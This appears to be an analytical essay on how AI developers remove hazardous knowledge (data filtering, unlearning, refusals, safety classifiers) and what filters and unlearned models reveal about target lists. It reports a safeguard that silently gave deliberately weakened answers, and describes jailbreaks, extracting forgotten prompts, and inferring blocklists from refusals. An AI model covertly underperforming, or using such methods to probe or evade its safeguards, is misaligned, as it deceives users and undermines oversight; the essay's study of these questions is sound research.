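# What filters, safety classifiers and unlearned models reveal about the hazardous knowledge removed from AI

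## How hazardous knowledge is removed and what the removal leaves behind

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the web. In the process it learns much of what the documents contain, and a small part of that knowledge could help someone do serious harm, mainly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Developers have four main ways to keep this knowledge out of their models or, failing that, out of the models' answers. Data filtering deletes documents on chosen subjects before training starts. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down certain requests. A safety classifier is a separate model that judges whether to block a request or an answer.

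All four methods need a target list, which states the subjects, questions or documents that a developer chose to remove or block. All four also produce or change something that other people may be able to see, such as a filter, a classifier, a refusal or an altered model. These leftovers are called removal artifacts. The worry is that an outsider could use an artifact to work out what is on the list. A list drawn up by specialists shows what they consider dangerous, and pointing to a dangerous idea can make others pursue it even if the idea was already public (an attention hazard).

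There is no agreed remedy. Some people think lists and filters should stay restricted. Others think outsiders need to see and test them, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the removal worked. Some researchers would rather build models that never learned the knowledge, so that a leaked list would do less harm. Much of the disagreement is factual, about how much an artifact reveals and to whom.

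### The four methods and their leftovers

Filtering comes earliest. The developer runs a program over the training documents and removes those on the chosen subjects. Because the collections are so large, the program has to use little compute per document. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes an alternative, lists the usual tools as keyword filters, rules of thumb and lightweight classifiers, all of them imperfect. For example, a developer who wanted a model ignorant of beekeeping might begin with a blocklist, a list of words such as "apiary" and "nectar flow" used to mark texts for removal or review. A small classifier could then separate beekeeping manuals from novels in which a character keeps bees. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier labs use basic filtering as part of their safety work, and the Deep Ignorance filter of Kyle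 O'Brien and colleagues is a published example.

Filtering leaves behind a blocklist, a classifier, the rejected documents and a model with a gap in its knowledge. The blocklist is close to a list of what the developer wanted to remove, but it is an ordinary file that the developer can keep on its own computers. The gap goes wherever the model goes. It may also be less complete than the developer hoped. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that early language models sometimes picked up knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data, and *DETER* (2026) warns that a model can learn a target subject even under sophisticated data selection.

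Unlearning changes a model that has already been trained. The idea grew out of privacy law. Under the European Union's data protection rules, people can ask a company to erase their personal data. Retraining a large model from scratch after every request would be too expensive, so researchers looked for ways to adjust the existing model. Hazardous knowledge is harder to remove than one person's records because it is a whole field without clear boundaries. The developer needs a forget set, meaning the examples that the method tries to remove. Anyone who already has the original model can compare it with the changed one.

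Refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in the model. The developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline, and the model generalizes to new ones with varying success. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes this as the primary safeguard against malicious use and notes that specially built prompts, known as jailbreaks, bypass it. The method leaves behind refusals, which anyone who can question the model can see.

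A safety classifier also leaves the knowledge in place, and sits between the model and the user. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, builds one. Staff write rules that separate allowed content from safeguarded content, use the rules to produce training data, and train a smaller model on the data. When the classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic also has the classifier block some questions that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous material. The public can see the switch to the other model, while the company holds the rules, the training data and the classifier.

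Whether the public should see a safeguard at work has been contentious. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it also carried a safeguard against requests for help with developing frontier language models, and this one gave no notice. Fortune (2026) reported that the model still answered such requests, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness. Anthropic said this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, the company made the safeguard visible. Its explanation, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, was that "Visible safeguards can be probed" and so take longer to get right. Anthropic was in effect treating the on-screen notice as a removal artifact, though it did not use that term.

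Some filters could reveal much more about what they block. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning for a growing series of requests, compares its own method with a filter that consists of a general-purpose language model and written instructions to decide whether a question refers to any author on a list. The test data come from TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and the instructions name every author the system should treat as forgotten. Anyone who obtained those instructions would have the complete target list.

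### One model for two groups of users

A safety classifier leaves the model's knowledge in place, so a developer can lift the classifier's restrictions for people it trusts. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, are a current example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents them as the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available to organizations that apply through a verification program for either the life sciences or cybersecurity. Mowshowitz's commentary on the release, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), also gives Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, is more explicit, describing two configurations "sharing identical model weights",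 the numbers that make up a trained model.

Li and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2024, but with two different models. Everyday users would get an unlearned model, and approved users, such as virology researchers and security professionals, would get the unrestricted original. The difference would matter if someone stole the public model's weights, because Fable's would give the thief Mythos rather than a copy damaged by unlearning.

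When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it named the areas that the model's classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). It also said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Naming these areas reveals much less than publishing the rules for what triggers the classifiers within each one.

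### What unlearning aims at

Unlearning has a formal definition, and there is a good deal of dispute about whether any practical method meets it. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define the goal by way of three models. The original model, trained on everything, gives its answers with probabilities $p_0$. An ideal model, which the developer has retrained from the start without the forget set, gives $p^*$. The unlearned model gives $p_u$, and the task is to bring $p_u$ as close to $p^*$ as possible:

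$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

$D$ measures the distance between two sets of answer probabilities, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the range of outcomes that the method can reach.

Exact unlearning means retraining the model without the chosen data. But unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining, so a developer seldom has $p^*$ to compare with. For local methods, which adjust the model using only the forget set, *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that matching a retrained model is an ill-posed goal, because the outcome depends on the order of the earlier training stages. Two developers could train on the same data in a different order, apply the same unlearning method, and get different results.

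Working methods therefore aim at a substitute. They define a loss, a number that training pushes down, with two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain term rises when the model gets worse, or merely different, on ordinary text, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much the retain term counts. If $\alpha$ is near zero, the method can ruin the whole model while removing the target knowledge, and if $\alpha$ is very large, the method hardly changes the model.

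The simplest forget term, gradient ascent, reverses normal training, so the model becomes less and less likely to produce the text in the forget set. This process has no natural stopping point, and Ren and colleagues report that it can badly degrade the rest of the model. Researchers added the retain term to limit this damage, and a later variant, negative preference optimization (NPO), slows the process down for the same reason.

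### WMDP and RMU

Testing any of this on real weapons knowledge would mean writing the knowledge down. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, WMDP, is a way around that problem. It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which academics and technical consultants wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. (The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a post announcing the first release, gives 4,157 questions and calls the accompanying unlearning method CUT. The paper's figure of 3,668 and its name for the method, RMU, have replaced these.)

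The questions test proxy knowledge, which is harmless but close enough to hazardous knowledge to stand in for it. Li and colleagues looked for precursors, neighbors and components of the hazardous knowledge. Similarly, someone could test whether a model knows a secret cake recipe by asking about creaming butter, a similar cake and the icing, without writing out the recipe. The hope is that a method that removes the proxy knowledge will also remove the hazardous knowledge and leave general science intact.

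Low scores on such a test are easier to interpret than high ones, because a model that fails likely lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, while one that passes may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. The published benchmark also shows readers which knowledge is considered hazardous, and experts screened it for sensitive items before release.

The same paper introduced RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. While ordinary training works on a model's outputs, RMU works on its activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next as the model processes a text. When the text belongs to the forget set, RMU trains the model to produce, partway through its layers, large activations pointing in a fixed random direction. The later layers cannot use these activations, so the model's ability to answer collapses. When the text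 is ordinary (the experiments used Wikipedia articles), the retain term keeps the activations close to those of an untouched copy of the original model. RMU therefore disrupts the processing of any text on the subject rather than finding and deleting individual facts.

Li and colleagues tried RMU on three openly available models. The forget set contained research papers and software documents on the target subjects but not the test questions, because the aim was to remove a whole field using a limited sample of it. They did not attempt chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Random guessing scores 25%, and the last column shows scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of general knowledge.

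| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Three older methods, which the team ran only on Zephyr, did much worse. The most effective of them on biology still left the model scoring 43.8% on that subject and lowered its general knowledge score by about seven points. Researchers still use RMU as a baseline, and *DETER*, from November 2026, compares its own method with it.

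Some of the damage does not show in the overall averages. Scores on college biology and college computer science held up, but scores on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the targeted knowledge, fell steeply. The losses included introductory material, so the model would be less useful to a virology student. Someone trying to work out the target list from the model would easily find where knowledge is missing, but the missing knowledge does not match the list exactly.

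To test whether RMU removes the knowledge, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer directly from the model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the team concluded that RMU does more than mask the information superficially. Ren and colleagues nonetheless classify RMU as suppression, their term for methods that control a model's output and accept that the model may still encode the material. The probe result does not rule that out. It shows that a simple classifier cannot reliably read the answers from the activations, but it is little evidence of what a more determined effort would find.

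### Four things an artifact can disclose

Suppose again that a developer has removed beekeeping from a model, and a stranger examines the result. The stranger might learn only that something was removed, because the model is oddly evasive or oddly bad at something. They might also learn that the subject was beekeeping. More precisely, they might learn the exact questions or documents in the forget set, such as a question about how to introduce a new queen to a hive. Or they might learn the removed content itself, in this case how to introduce the queen.

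An unlearned model can stop producing forgotten content while its behavior around the forgotten items still reveals what they were. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) distinguishes this from content leakage, in which a model can still produce what it should have forgotten. With NPO, for instance, the model largely stopped giving the forgotten answers, yet the researchers could reconstruct a large fraction of the forgotten questions.

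How much this matters depends on what is revealed. Revealing that an AI company withholds help with biological weapons matters little, because people already expect it. A list of specific questions would be more sensitive, because it could show which details the specialists thought decisive, even if the answers stayed hidden. If the hazardous knowledge itself is revealed, the removal has failed.

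### What the observer has access to

Someone with closer access to the same artifact can learn more from it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which deals with outside testers, distinguishes black-box access (asking questions and reading outputs), grey-box access (a limited view of the internals, or the ability to train the model further) and white-box access (the full internals). A slightly different division is more useful for target lists.

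Most users of a commercial chatbot have text-only access, meaning they can only ask the model questions and read its answers. Some services also return the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, which can show that an answer was a close call even when its wording suggests certainty. A person with the weights can run the model in private, inspect its activations and train it further. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware can do this. Someone with copies of the model from before and after the removal can also compare the two.

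The pair sounds like the worst case, and for recovering the list it may well be, since the differences between the two models are traces of the removal. But whoever holds the earlier model already has its knowledge. They do not need to undo anything, because they can ask the earlier model directly. What the comparison mainly adds is a pointer to the parts that somebody thought worth removing. That could be valuable to a person who does not know what to ask, and it is worth very little to one who does. (Filtering does not ordinarily create a pair, because the developer trains only the filtered model. Researchers who want to measure a filter's effect do train an unfiltered twin, though, and if they publish both, the public has something very like one.)

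### Why a refusal is weak evidence

It is tempting to reason that if a model turns a question down, the topic must be on the list. Some invented numbers show why this is usually a bad inference. Say there are 10,000 harmless topics and a developer has removed 20 of them. The model refuses 19 of the 20. It also refuses 2% of the other 9,980 by mistake, which comes to about 200. Someone who asked about every topic would collect about 219 refusals, and the share of true targets among them would be

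$$\frac{19}{19 + 200} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9%. The model handles 95% of the targets and 98% of everything else correctly, and still more than nine refusals in ten point at nothing. There are just so many more topics off the list than on it.

The refusals still narrow the outsider's search. Before any questions, a given topic had a 0.2% chance of being a target. After a refusal the chance is about 9%, more than forty times higher, and the outsider has 219 topics to sort through instead of 10,000. Someone who already knew the field could perhaps do the rest of the sorting by judgment, but a novice would waste most of their effort.

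How much refusals reveal about the list depends heavily on how many of them are mistaken. In Anthropic's own testing, the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. If an improvement of that size reduced the mistaken refusals in the invented example from 200 to 30, the share of true targets among refused topics would rise from 9% to 39%. Users reasonably want fewer mistaken refusals, but removing them makes the remaining refusals a better guide to the list.

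The example also assumes that mistakes fall at random, but a safety margin makes them cluster near the true targets. An outsider could then infer the subject fairly reliably from where the refusals cluster, but not which questions within the cluster the developer meant to target.

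## The case for keeping target lists and filters restricted

In the invented example, refusals narrowed an outsider's search from 10,000 topics to 219. People who want to keep target lists restricted worry about this kind of narrowing. A list can be dangerous even if it contains no answers or instructions, because the reader no longer has to work out what to look for.

Much of the vocabulary for this worry comes from *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the six ways he lists for such information to spread are relevant to target lists. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, which a capable reader may be able to work out. Bostrom's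 example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Even showing that such a bomb is possible helps others, because they then know that the effort can succeed. An attention hazard comes from pointing to such details or ideas, even if they are already public.

In beekeeping, full instructions for introducing a new queen would be data, and the thought alone that a hive can be made to accept a queen from outside would be an idea. The attention hazard would be a famous beekeeper saying that the page on introducing queens is the most important one in the manuals.

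Bostrom argues that drawing attention to a danger can itself be harmful, because there are countless ways to do harm and an adversary faces a "vast search task" in finding the ones most likely to work. The better defenders focus on their worst vulnerabilities, he concludes, the more useful their conclusions become to an attacker. A good target list is one such conclusion. But Bostrom was cataloging possible harms, and he says explicitly that he does not try to determine how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. His typology explains how a list could do damage but is not evidence that one has.

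### What the experts' selection is worth

Suppose a beekeeper has collected 10,000 tips from old manuals. Twenty of them would double the honey crop, and the only way to find out which is to try one each season. With $N$ tips, of which $k$ are good, the average number of seasons up to and including the first success is

$$\frac{N+1}{k+1}$$

which here comes to about 476. Now an expert hands over a list of 40 tips that includes all twenty good ones. The average drops to 41/21, or just under two seasons. If the expert also ranks the list correctly, one season is enough. Every tip was in the manuals all along, and the expert has explained none of them. All of the gain comes from selection and ranking, which is why a compiled list can be worse than its scattered parts.

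The calculation assumes that the beekeeper cannot judge a tip without trying it. A master beekeeper would gain much less from the list because they could rule out most of the 10,000 tips at a glance. So the list most helps someone who is able to carry out a plan but doesn't know which one to choose.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) reach a similar conclusion about biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Defenders can share easily discovered hazards widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers probably know them already or will soon find them. If the likely attackers are many and unsophisticated, publicizing even an easily discovered hazard is risky, because many of them would not have found it alone. Lewis and colleagues also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest pieces to discover are the most hazardous to reveal.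 A detailed target list could identify those pieces.

A compilation can also grow without anyone planning it. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, the MIT biotechnologist Kevin Esvelt (2018) argues that each citation of an already public hazard seems nearly harmless, but that together they put dangerous technical details within everyone's reach. He deliberately left the citations out of that passage and told readers so.

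### The dispute over identifying dangerous viruses

Biologists have had a similar argument for years. Some collect viruses from wild animals and test which ones could cause a pandemic, hoping to prevent one. Others fear that identifying those viruses would amount to publishing a list of weapons.

Esvelt (2021), in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, presented the second position to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He argued that thousands of people have the laboratory skills to misuse a pandemic virus once someone has identified it, but they don't know which viruses could cause a pandemic. Nature contains millions of viruses, of which probably only a few hundred could. Attackers would not bother to make a virus without at least marginal confidence that it would cause a pandemic, and gaining even that much confidence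 takes experiments that Esvelt compares to nuclear tests. Small hostile groups generally cannot do research on this scale. Leading scientists had spent well over $100 million on the search without finding a truly credible threat. Public research could therefore give attackers the identification they could not make on their own.

Esvelt has responded to the obvious objection that somebody will do the research anyway, so the well-intentioned should do it first. He replied that small groups probably cannot do it, that any delay gives others time to build defenses, and that powerful states have little use for a weapon that would also kill their own people. His 2022 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) adds that a whole list of such viruses is more dangerous than any single entry, because one person with the list could start several pandemics at once. *Rapid Proliferation of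 Pandemic Research* (2021) likewise singles out systematic efforts to characterize animal viruses as a security risk.

Virologists who work in the field disagree. Runstadler, Lowen and colleagues (2023), in *Field Research Is Essential to Counter Virological Threats*, argue that sustained monitoring of wild animals gives the world time to prepare, and that a proposed extension of security oversight to such monitoring could paralyze it. Aatresh and Lipsitch (2025), in *What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure development?*, looked for evidence of one promised benefit, that finding viruses in animals leads to earlier vaccines, and found it lacking. Lowen, Runstadler and Lakdawala (2026), in *The value of virological research in wildlife*, answered that vaccines are the wrong measure of this work. Even if no vaccine follows, knowing where a dangerous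 virus is circulating lets authorities protect farm workers and warn nearby communities.

Lowen and colleagues conceded that simply cataloging potential threats probably has little direct benefit for public health at present. Lipsitch and Aatresh (2026), in *Reply to Lowen et al.*, emphasized this concession because funders had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on cataloging and its supporters had proposed billions more. The exchange was mainly about benefits rather than misuse, but the concession matters when weighing a list's risks. Both sides see more use in monitoring known dangers in particular places than in a general catalog.

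The comparison with AI is imperfect because virus hunters produce new knowledge, whereas a developer compiling a target list mostly selects from existing documents. Esvelt's remarks about citations are therefore closer to the AI case than his remarks about experiments. His argument also depends on identification being the hard step, which is true in some fields but not others. Lewis and colleagues point out that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a large state could build a nuclear weapon, while a single person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. By that reasoning, a list of specific software flaws needs much more protection than a list of topics in nuclear physics.

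Even for viruses, experts disagree about how much harm publicity does. After a team assembled an animal virus from commercially made DNA and published its work, Esvelt conceded in 2018 that specialists already knew this was possible, but he objected that the news coverage explained the implications to everybody else. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, a paper on the same experiment, concludes that publication did not appreciably raise the risk from most types of actors. Esvelt's concession about specialists is consistent with that conclusion, but it doesn't settle what happens when a less expert group starts paying attention.

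### Al-Qaeda and the Western warnings

René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna document a case of this in their account of al-Qaeda's biological weapons program for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. They draw partly on files from a computer that a journalist bought in Kabul. In April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to the head of the group's military committee about chemical and biological weapons. Despite the weapons' extreme danger, he wrote, the group had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by voicing concern, again and again, about how easy they were to make. The two men started the program the following month, after studying Western books and publications, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

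Pita and Gunaratna suggest that the warning may have been a 1997 television appearance by the US defense secretary, William Cohen. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to a Japanese cult's chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both could have contributed. Still, al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the explanation, so his message is unusually direct evidence that a warning can create interest in what it warns against.

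It is much weaker evidence that the advertisement does damage. The first scientist the group recruited failed to obtain the material he needed, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The group had to abandon its laboratory after the US-led intervention in Afghanistan in October 2001. Al-Zawahiri had thought finding a specialist would be the fastest way forward. A detailed list could have replaced part of a specialist's work, but it would not have supplied the material.

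Lewis and colleagues report a similar, older case. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that they thought the weapons were useful, and it developed its own. In both cases, a general statement of concern was enough to start a program, without a list.

### Filters that are sensitive in themselves

A filter that picks out hazardous documents for removal could also pick them out for an attacker. The risk of releasing a filter depends on how it works. An Anthropic study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), compared several ways to detect documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

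The filter that needed the least compute used a blocklist. The team compiled harmful named entities from these fields and scored each document by how densely the names appeared. Anyone who obtained the list would need no technical skill to use it.

Another method relied on what the team called a canary model, which it made in one version by training a language model on harmful documents. A model predicts text better when it resembles what the model has learned from. The filter therefore compares the canary's prediction error on a document $d$ with that of an ordinary model:

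$$s(d) = L_{\text{ordinary}}(d) - L_{\text{canary}}(d)$$

If the canary does much better, $s(d)$ is large and the filter marks the document as harmful. To use this method, the developer must build a model that specializes in the material it wants to remove. If the canary leaked, it could disclose some of that material, and not just the subjects that a leaked list of names would disclose.

Chen and colleagues chose a small language model trained on labeled examples of harmful and harmless text. It reached an F1 score of 0.94 on test documents written by other models. (F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that the filter flags, and 1 is perfect.) A much larger model working from written rules reached 0.96 but would have cost too much to run on the whole collection.

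The team then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. At the setting it selected, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing alone scores 25%, the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

General knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss. The drop in hazardous knowledge is real but modest, partly because the unfiltered model had little of it.

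Adding the list of names to the trained classifier did not consistently improve the balance between safety and usefulness. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier was already catching much of the material that contained the names. In this experiment, the most revealing filter was therefore unnecessary, and a developer in the same position could avoid some of the risk of disclosure by not using one. The chosen classifier and its labeled examples still need protection. The post describes the list and the canary without releasing either, and does not discuss how sensitive they are.

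Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem, because they check orders against a list of dangerous sequences. In 2018, Esvelt proposed keeping the database behind these checks private. One-way encryption would turn each entry into a code that a computer could compare with an order but could not practically turn back into the original. The experts who added entries would not see one another's additions, so none of them would hold the full list. The design is attractive, but it relies on exact matches between sequences. Two writers can explain the same thing without sharing a sentence, so a text filter that recognized only exact matches would miss most of the material it was meant to catch.

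### The lists that governments already publish

The main objection to secrecy is that governments publish their own lists of dangerous agents. Lewis and colleagues mention the list of pathogens and toxins published by the Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinates export controls. They also mention the US Select Agent List, which covers pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only under federal rules. If anyone can look up the names, an AI company seems to gain little by hiding its own list.

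None of the papers above discusses the target lists of AI developers, but their arguments support a reply. Governments publish their own lists so that laboratories and exporters can follow the rules, and these lists name broad classes of material without singling out the one fact that an attacker is missing. US policy on risky research is more specific, combining certain listed agents with seven published types of experiment, but it is still far from naming individual questions. A developer's target list can name a single question or document. If the restricted subject were beekeeping, the public list would say "beekeeping", while the developer's list could include "how to introduce a new queen".

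The reply is sound as far as it goes, but category names aren't necessarily harmless. Al-Zawahiri said his own interest came from general warnings. A better argument is that naming a category adds little when everyone already expects it to be restricted, as people expect AI companies to restrict knowledge about biological weapons. Bostrom would accept only part of this, since he holds that further discussion of a public idea can still make it more salient. There is also no obvious point at which a category becomes a detail. Lewis and colleagues find no clear line between dangerous and benign biology, so a developer has to draw its own.

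A developer can still announce a danger without giving the details. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, did name the affected algorithms, but those weaknesses put no system then in use at risk.

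Restriction is also easier to reverse, since a developer can publish a withheld list later but cannot take back a published one. Esvelt makes this point about technical hazards in general, arguing that a single well-meaning scientist is enough to release one permanently. Lewis and colleagues add that information can become more hazardous as the techniques for using it get cheaper, so a list that is safe to publish today may not stay safe. They also regard uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it.

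Secrecy can also backfire, however. Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers a clumsy attempt at concealment may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. (His example is *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.) Secrecy can also hinder defenders, as Lewis and colleagues show with a toxin that researchers reported in 2013. The discoverers believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it, so they published their findings without its genetic sequence. Withholding the sequence sharply limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment and made it harder for others to discover that they were wrong. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work.

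## The case for letting outsiders see and test what was removed

People who want outsiders to inspect target lists worry about mistakes like the one over the toxin, which secrecy made harder to discover. The specialists who draw up a list can miss something dangerous or include something harmless, and a company can add subjects for commercial or political reasons. If no outsider sees the list, only the people who wrote it can correct it, and they may not know that anything is wrong.

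Users can't easily tell when a developer has removed a subject from a model, because a model that happens to know little about beekeeping gives much the same vague answers as one whose developer removed the subject on purpose. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, gives a political example in an essay reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025). Someone who asks a chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 cannot tell whether its maker altered the answer to correct errors or under pressure from the Chinese government, though the chatbots Zittrain tried gave straightforward accounts. Zittrain wants developers to disclose such interventions because they can be social and moral judgments as well as technical ones. He adds that safeguards could keep adversaries from exploiting the disclosures.

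His model is Lumen, a database at his center that has long recorded changes Google makes to its search results after legal demands. Lumen covers copyright demands but not yet privacy demands, because of what he calls complications. Presumably one complication is that publishing a request to hide something can reveal it. Publishing a target list of hazardous knowledge has the same problem, so Lumen doesn't yet offer a precedent for the hardest part of the AI case.

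### Hidden lists that outsiders have read

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off, sometimes in the middle of a word, when it was about to print certain names, including Zittrain's. When he asked who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, the chatbot named two colleagues and left him out. "David Mayer" was the first name to draw wide attention. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that OpenAI quietly fixed that one while several others still produced an error. For some of the names, the reason was obvious. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, for example, had taken legal action after ChatGPT falsely said he had been arrested for bribery, according to the Deccan Herald.

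OpenAI told Zittrain that the list was tiny and that it blocked names because of privacy requests or because the model repeatedly produced false claims about the person. The filter was a patch from early 2023 that the company had left largely unchanged. Zittrain had never complained. Apparently someone at OpenAI had spot-checked the model's output on a few professors, seen fabrications about him and added his name. The company told The New York Times that it had added "David Mayer" by mistake. Even a very short list contained at least one clear error, and OpenAI corrected it only after people outside the company had publicized it.

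GitHub's Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, had a longer list. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, identified 1,170 words that stopped Copilot from responding, although GitHub had stored them in encoded form. NYU Tandon's *Banned* reports that the list contained offensive terms but also "Israel," "Palestine," "communist," "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries seemed meant more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users. Such word filters also interfere with ordinary work. In a thread on GitHub's forum, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a programmer in the fashion industry complained that categories such as age and gender were essential to the software and entirely apolitical.

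The most thorough investigation concerned a much more trivial filter, the one Apple applied to messages that customers had engraved on its products. *Engrave Danger* (2021), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, documented 1,105 filtering rules across six regions. In mainland China the rules covered dissidents' names and general terms for religion, democracy and human rights. Some of this political filtering also applied in Hong Kong and in Taiwan, where Citizen Lab knew of no legal justification for it. A customer in Taiwan could not engrave "supreme leader" on an iPad. The rules for China also blocked the names of ten people surnamed Zhang, most of no clear significance. Citizen Lab found the same names on a list used to censor a Chinese company's products and concluded that Apple had copied them without knowing why they were on it. Journalists had already reported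 that Apple's filter rejected common swear words but accepted "NAZI".

Apple replied in a letter, quoted in The Washington Times (2021), that it had no single global list. It said that its teams assessed local laws and cultural sensitivities, and that no government agency had taken part. Six months later Citizen Lab repeated the tests for *Engrave Condition* (2022). Apple had dropped 31 rules in Taiwan, nearly all of them political, but in Hong Kong it still blocked phrases such as "freedom of the press". Citizen Lab thought it plausible that Apple wanted to please the Chinese government, but could not confirm this without the company's records. Apple had not answered Citizen Lab's further questions when the second report came out.

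These cases are good evidence that hidden lists contain mistakes and that exposing them sometimes leads to corrections. They are weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge, because the entries were harmless. Nobody becomes more dangerous by learning that Copilot blocked the word "liberal", so publishing the list did the public almost no harm. The ChatGPT names are a partial exception, since anyone who had asked for privacy now risked appearing in the newspapers. Publishing a list of specific biology questions would be far more harmful.

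The way the companies made their lists is still relevant to filters for hazardous knowledge. One company copied entries from elsewhere, and another relied on spot checks and then left its list unchanged for almost two years. A list of weapons-related subjects probably gets more expert attention than an engraving filter, but outsiders cannot check this.

### A refusal the developer did not know about

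In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) extend the accountability argument to refusals. They argue that as people get more of their information through language models, hidden restrictions can shape public debate in ways that are hard to notice. Ordinary tests cover only problems that somebody has already thought of, so users, researchers and policymakers need a list of what each model refuses, including subjects nobody expected.

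Their best example is a model that the AI search company Perplexity built from a version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that refuses many subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Perplexity trained it further to remove the censorship, tested the result on a fixed set of questions and presented it as "decensored". Rager and colleagues examined both the full model and a compressed version that stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. The compressed version refused questions on ten groups of topics that the full version answered. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full version described the protests, while the compressed version said it could not answer.

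A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full version but had been running the compressed one in its service for software developers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

Perplexity wanted the refusals gone but missed them because it had tested a different version from the one its customers used. This makes a better argument for outside testing than a case of deliberate censorship would. A developer that removes hazardous knowledge could likewise lose a safeguard in compression, or block more than it intended, without noticing.

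A map of refusals does not show which ones the developer intended, though. Rager and colleagues cannot tell whether a refusal comes from deliberate training or from a model generalizing too far, and they say they would need access to the training data to find out. Their search recovered most of the known topics in a controlled test, but it also needs a kind of access that most popular commercial services do not offer.

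They also found that the models refused similar subjects when it came to illegal activities but differed sharply on politics. This should make the dispute easier to resolve, because publishing the political subjects that models refuse would teach the public the most and do the least harm. For weapons, it may be enough for the public to know that a model refuses the category, since a citizen worried about censorship has little use for the individual questions within it.

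### What developers leave out about data filtering

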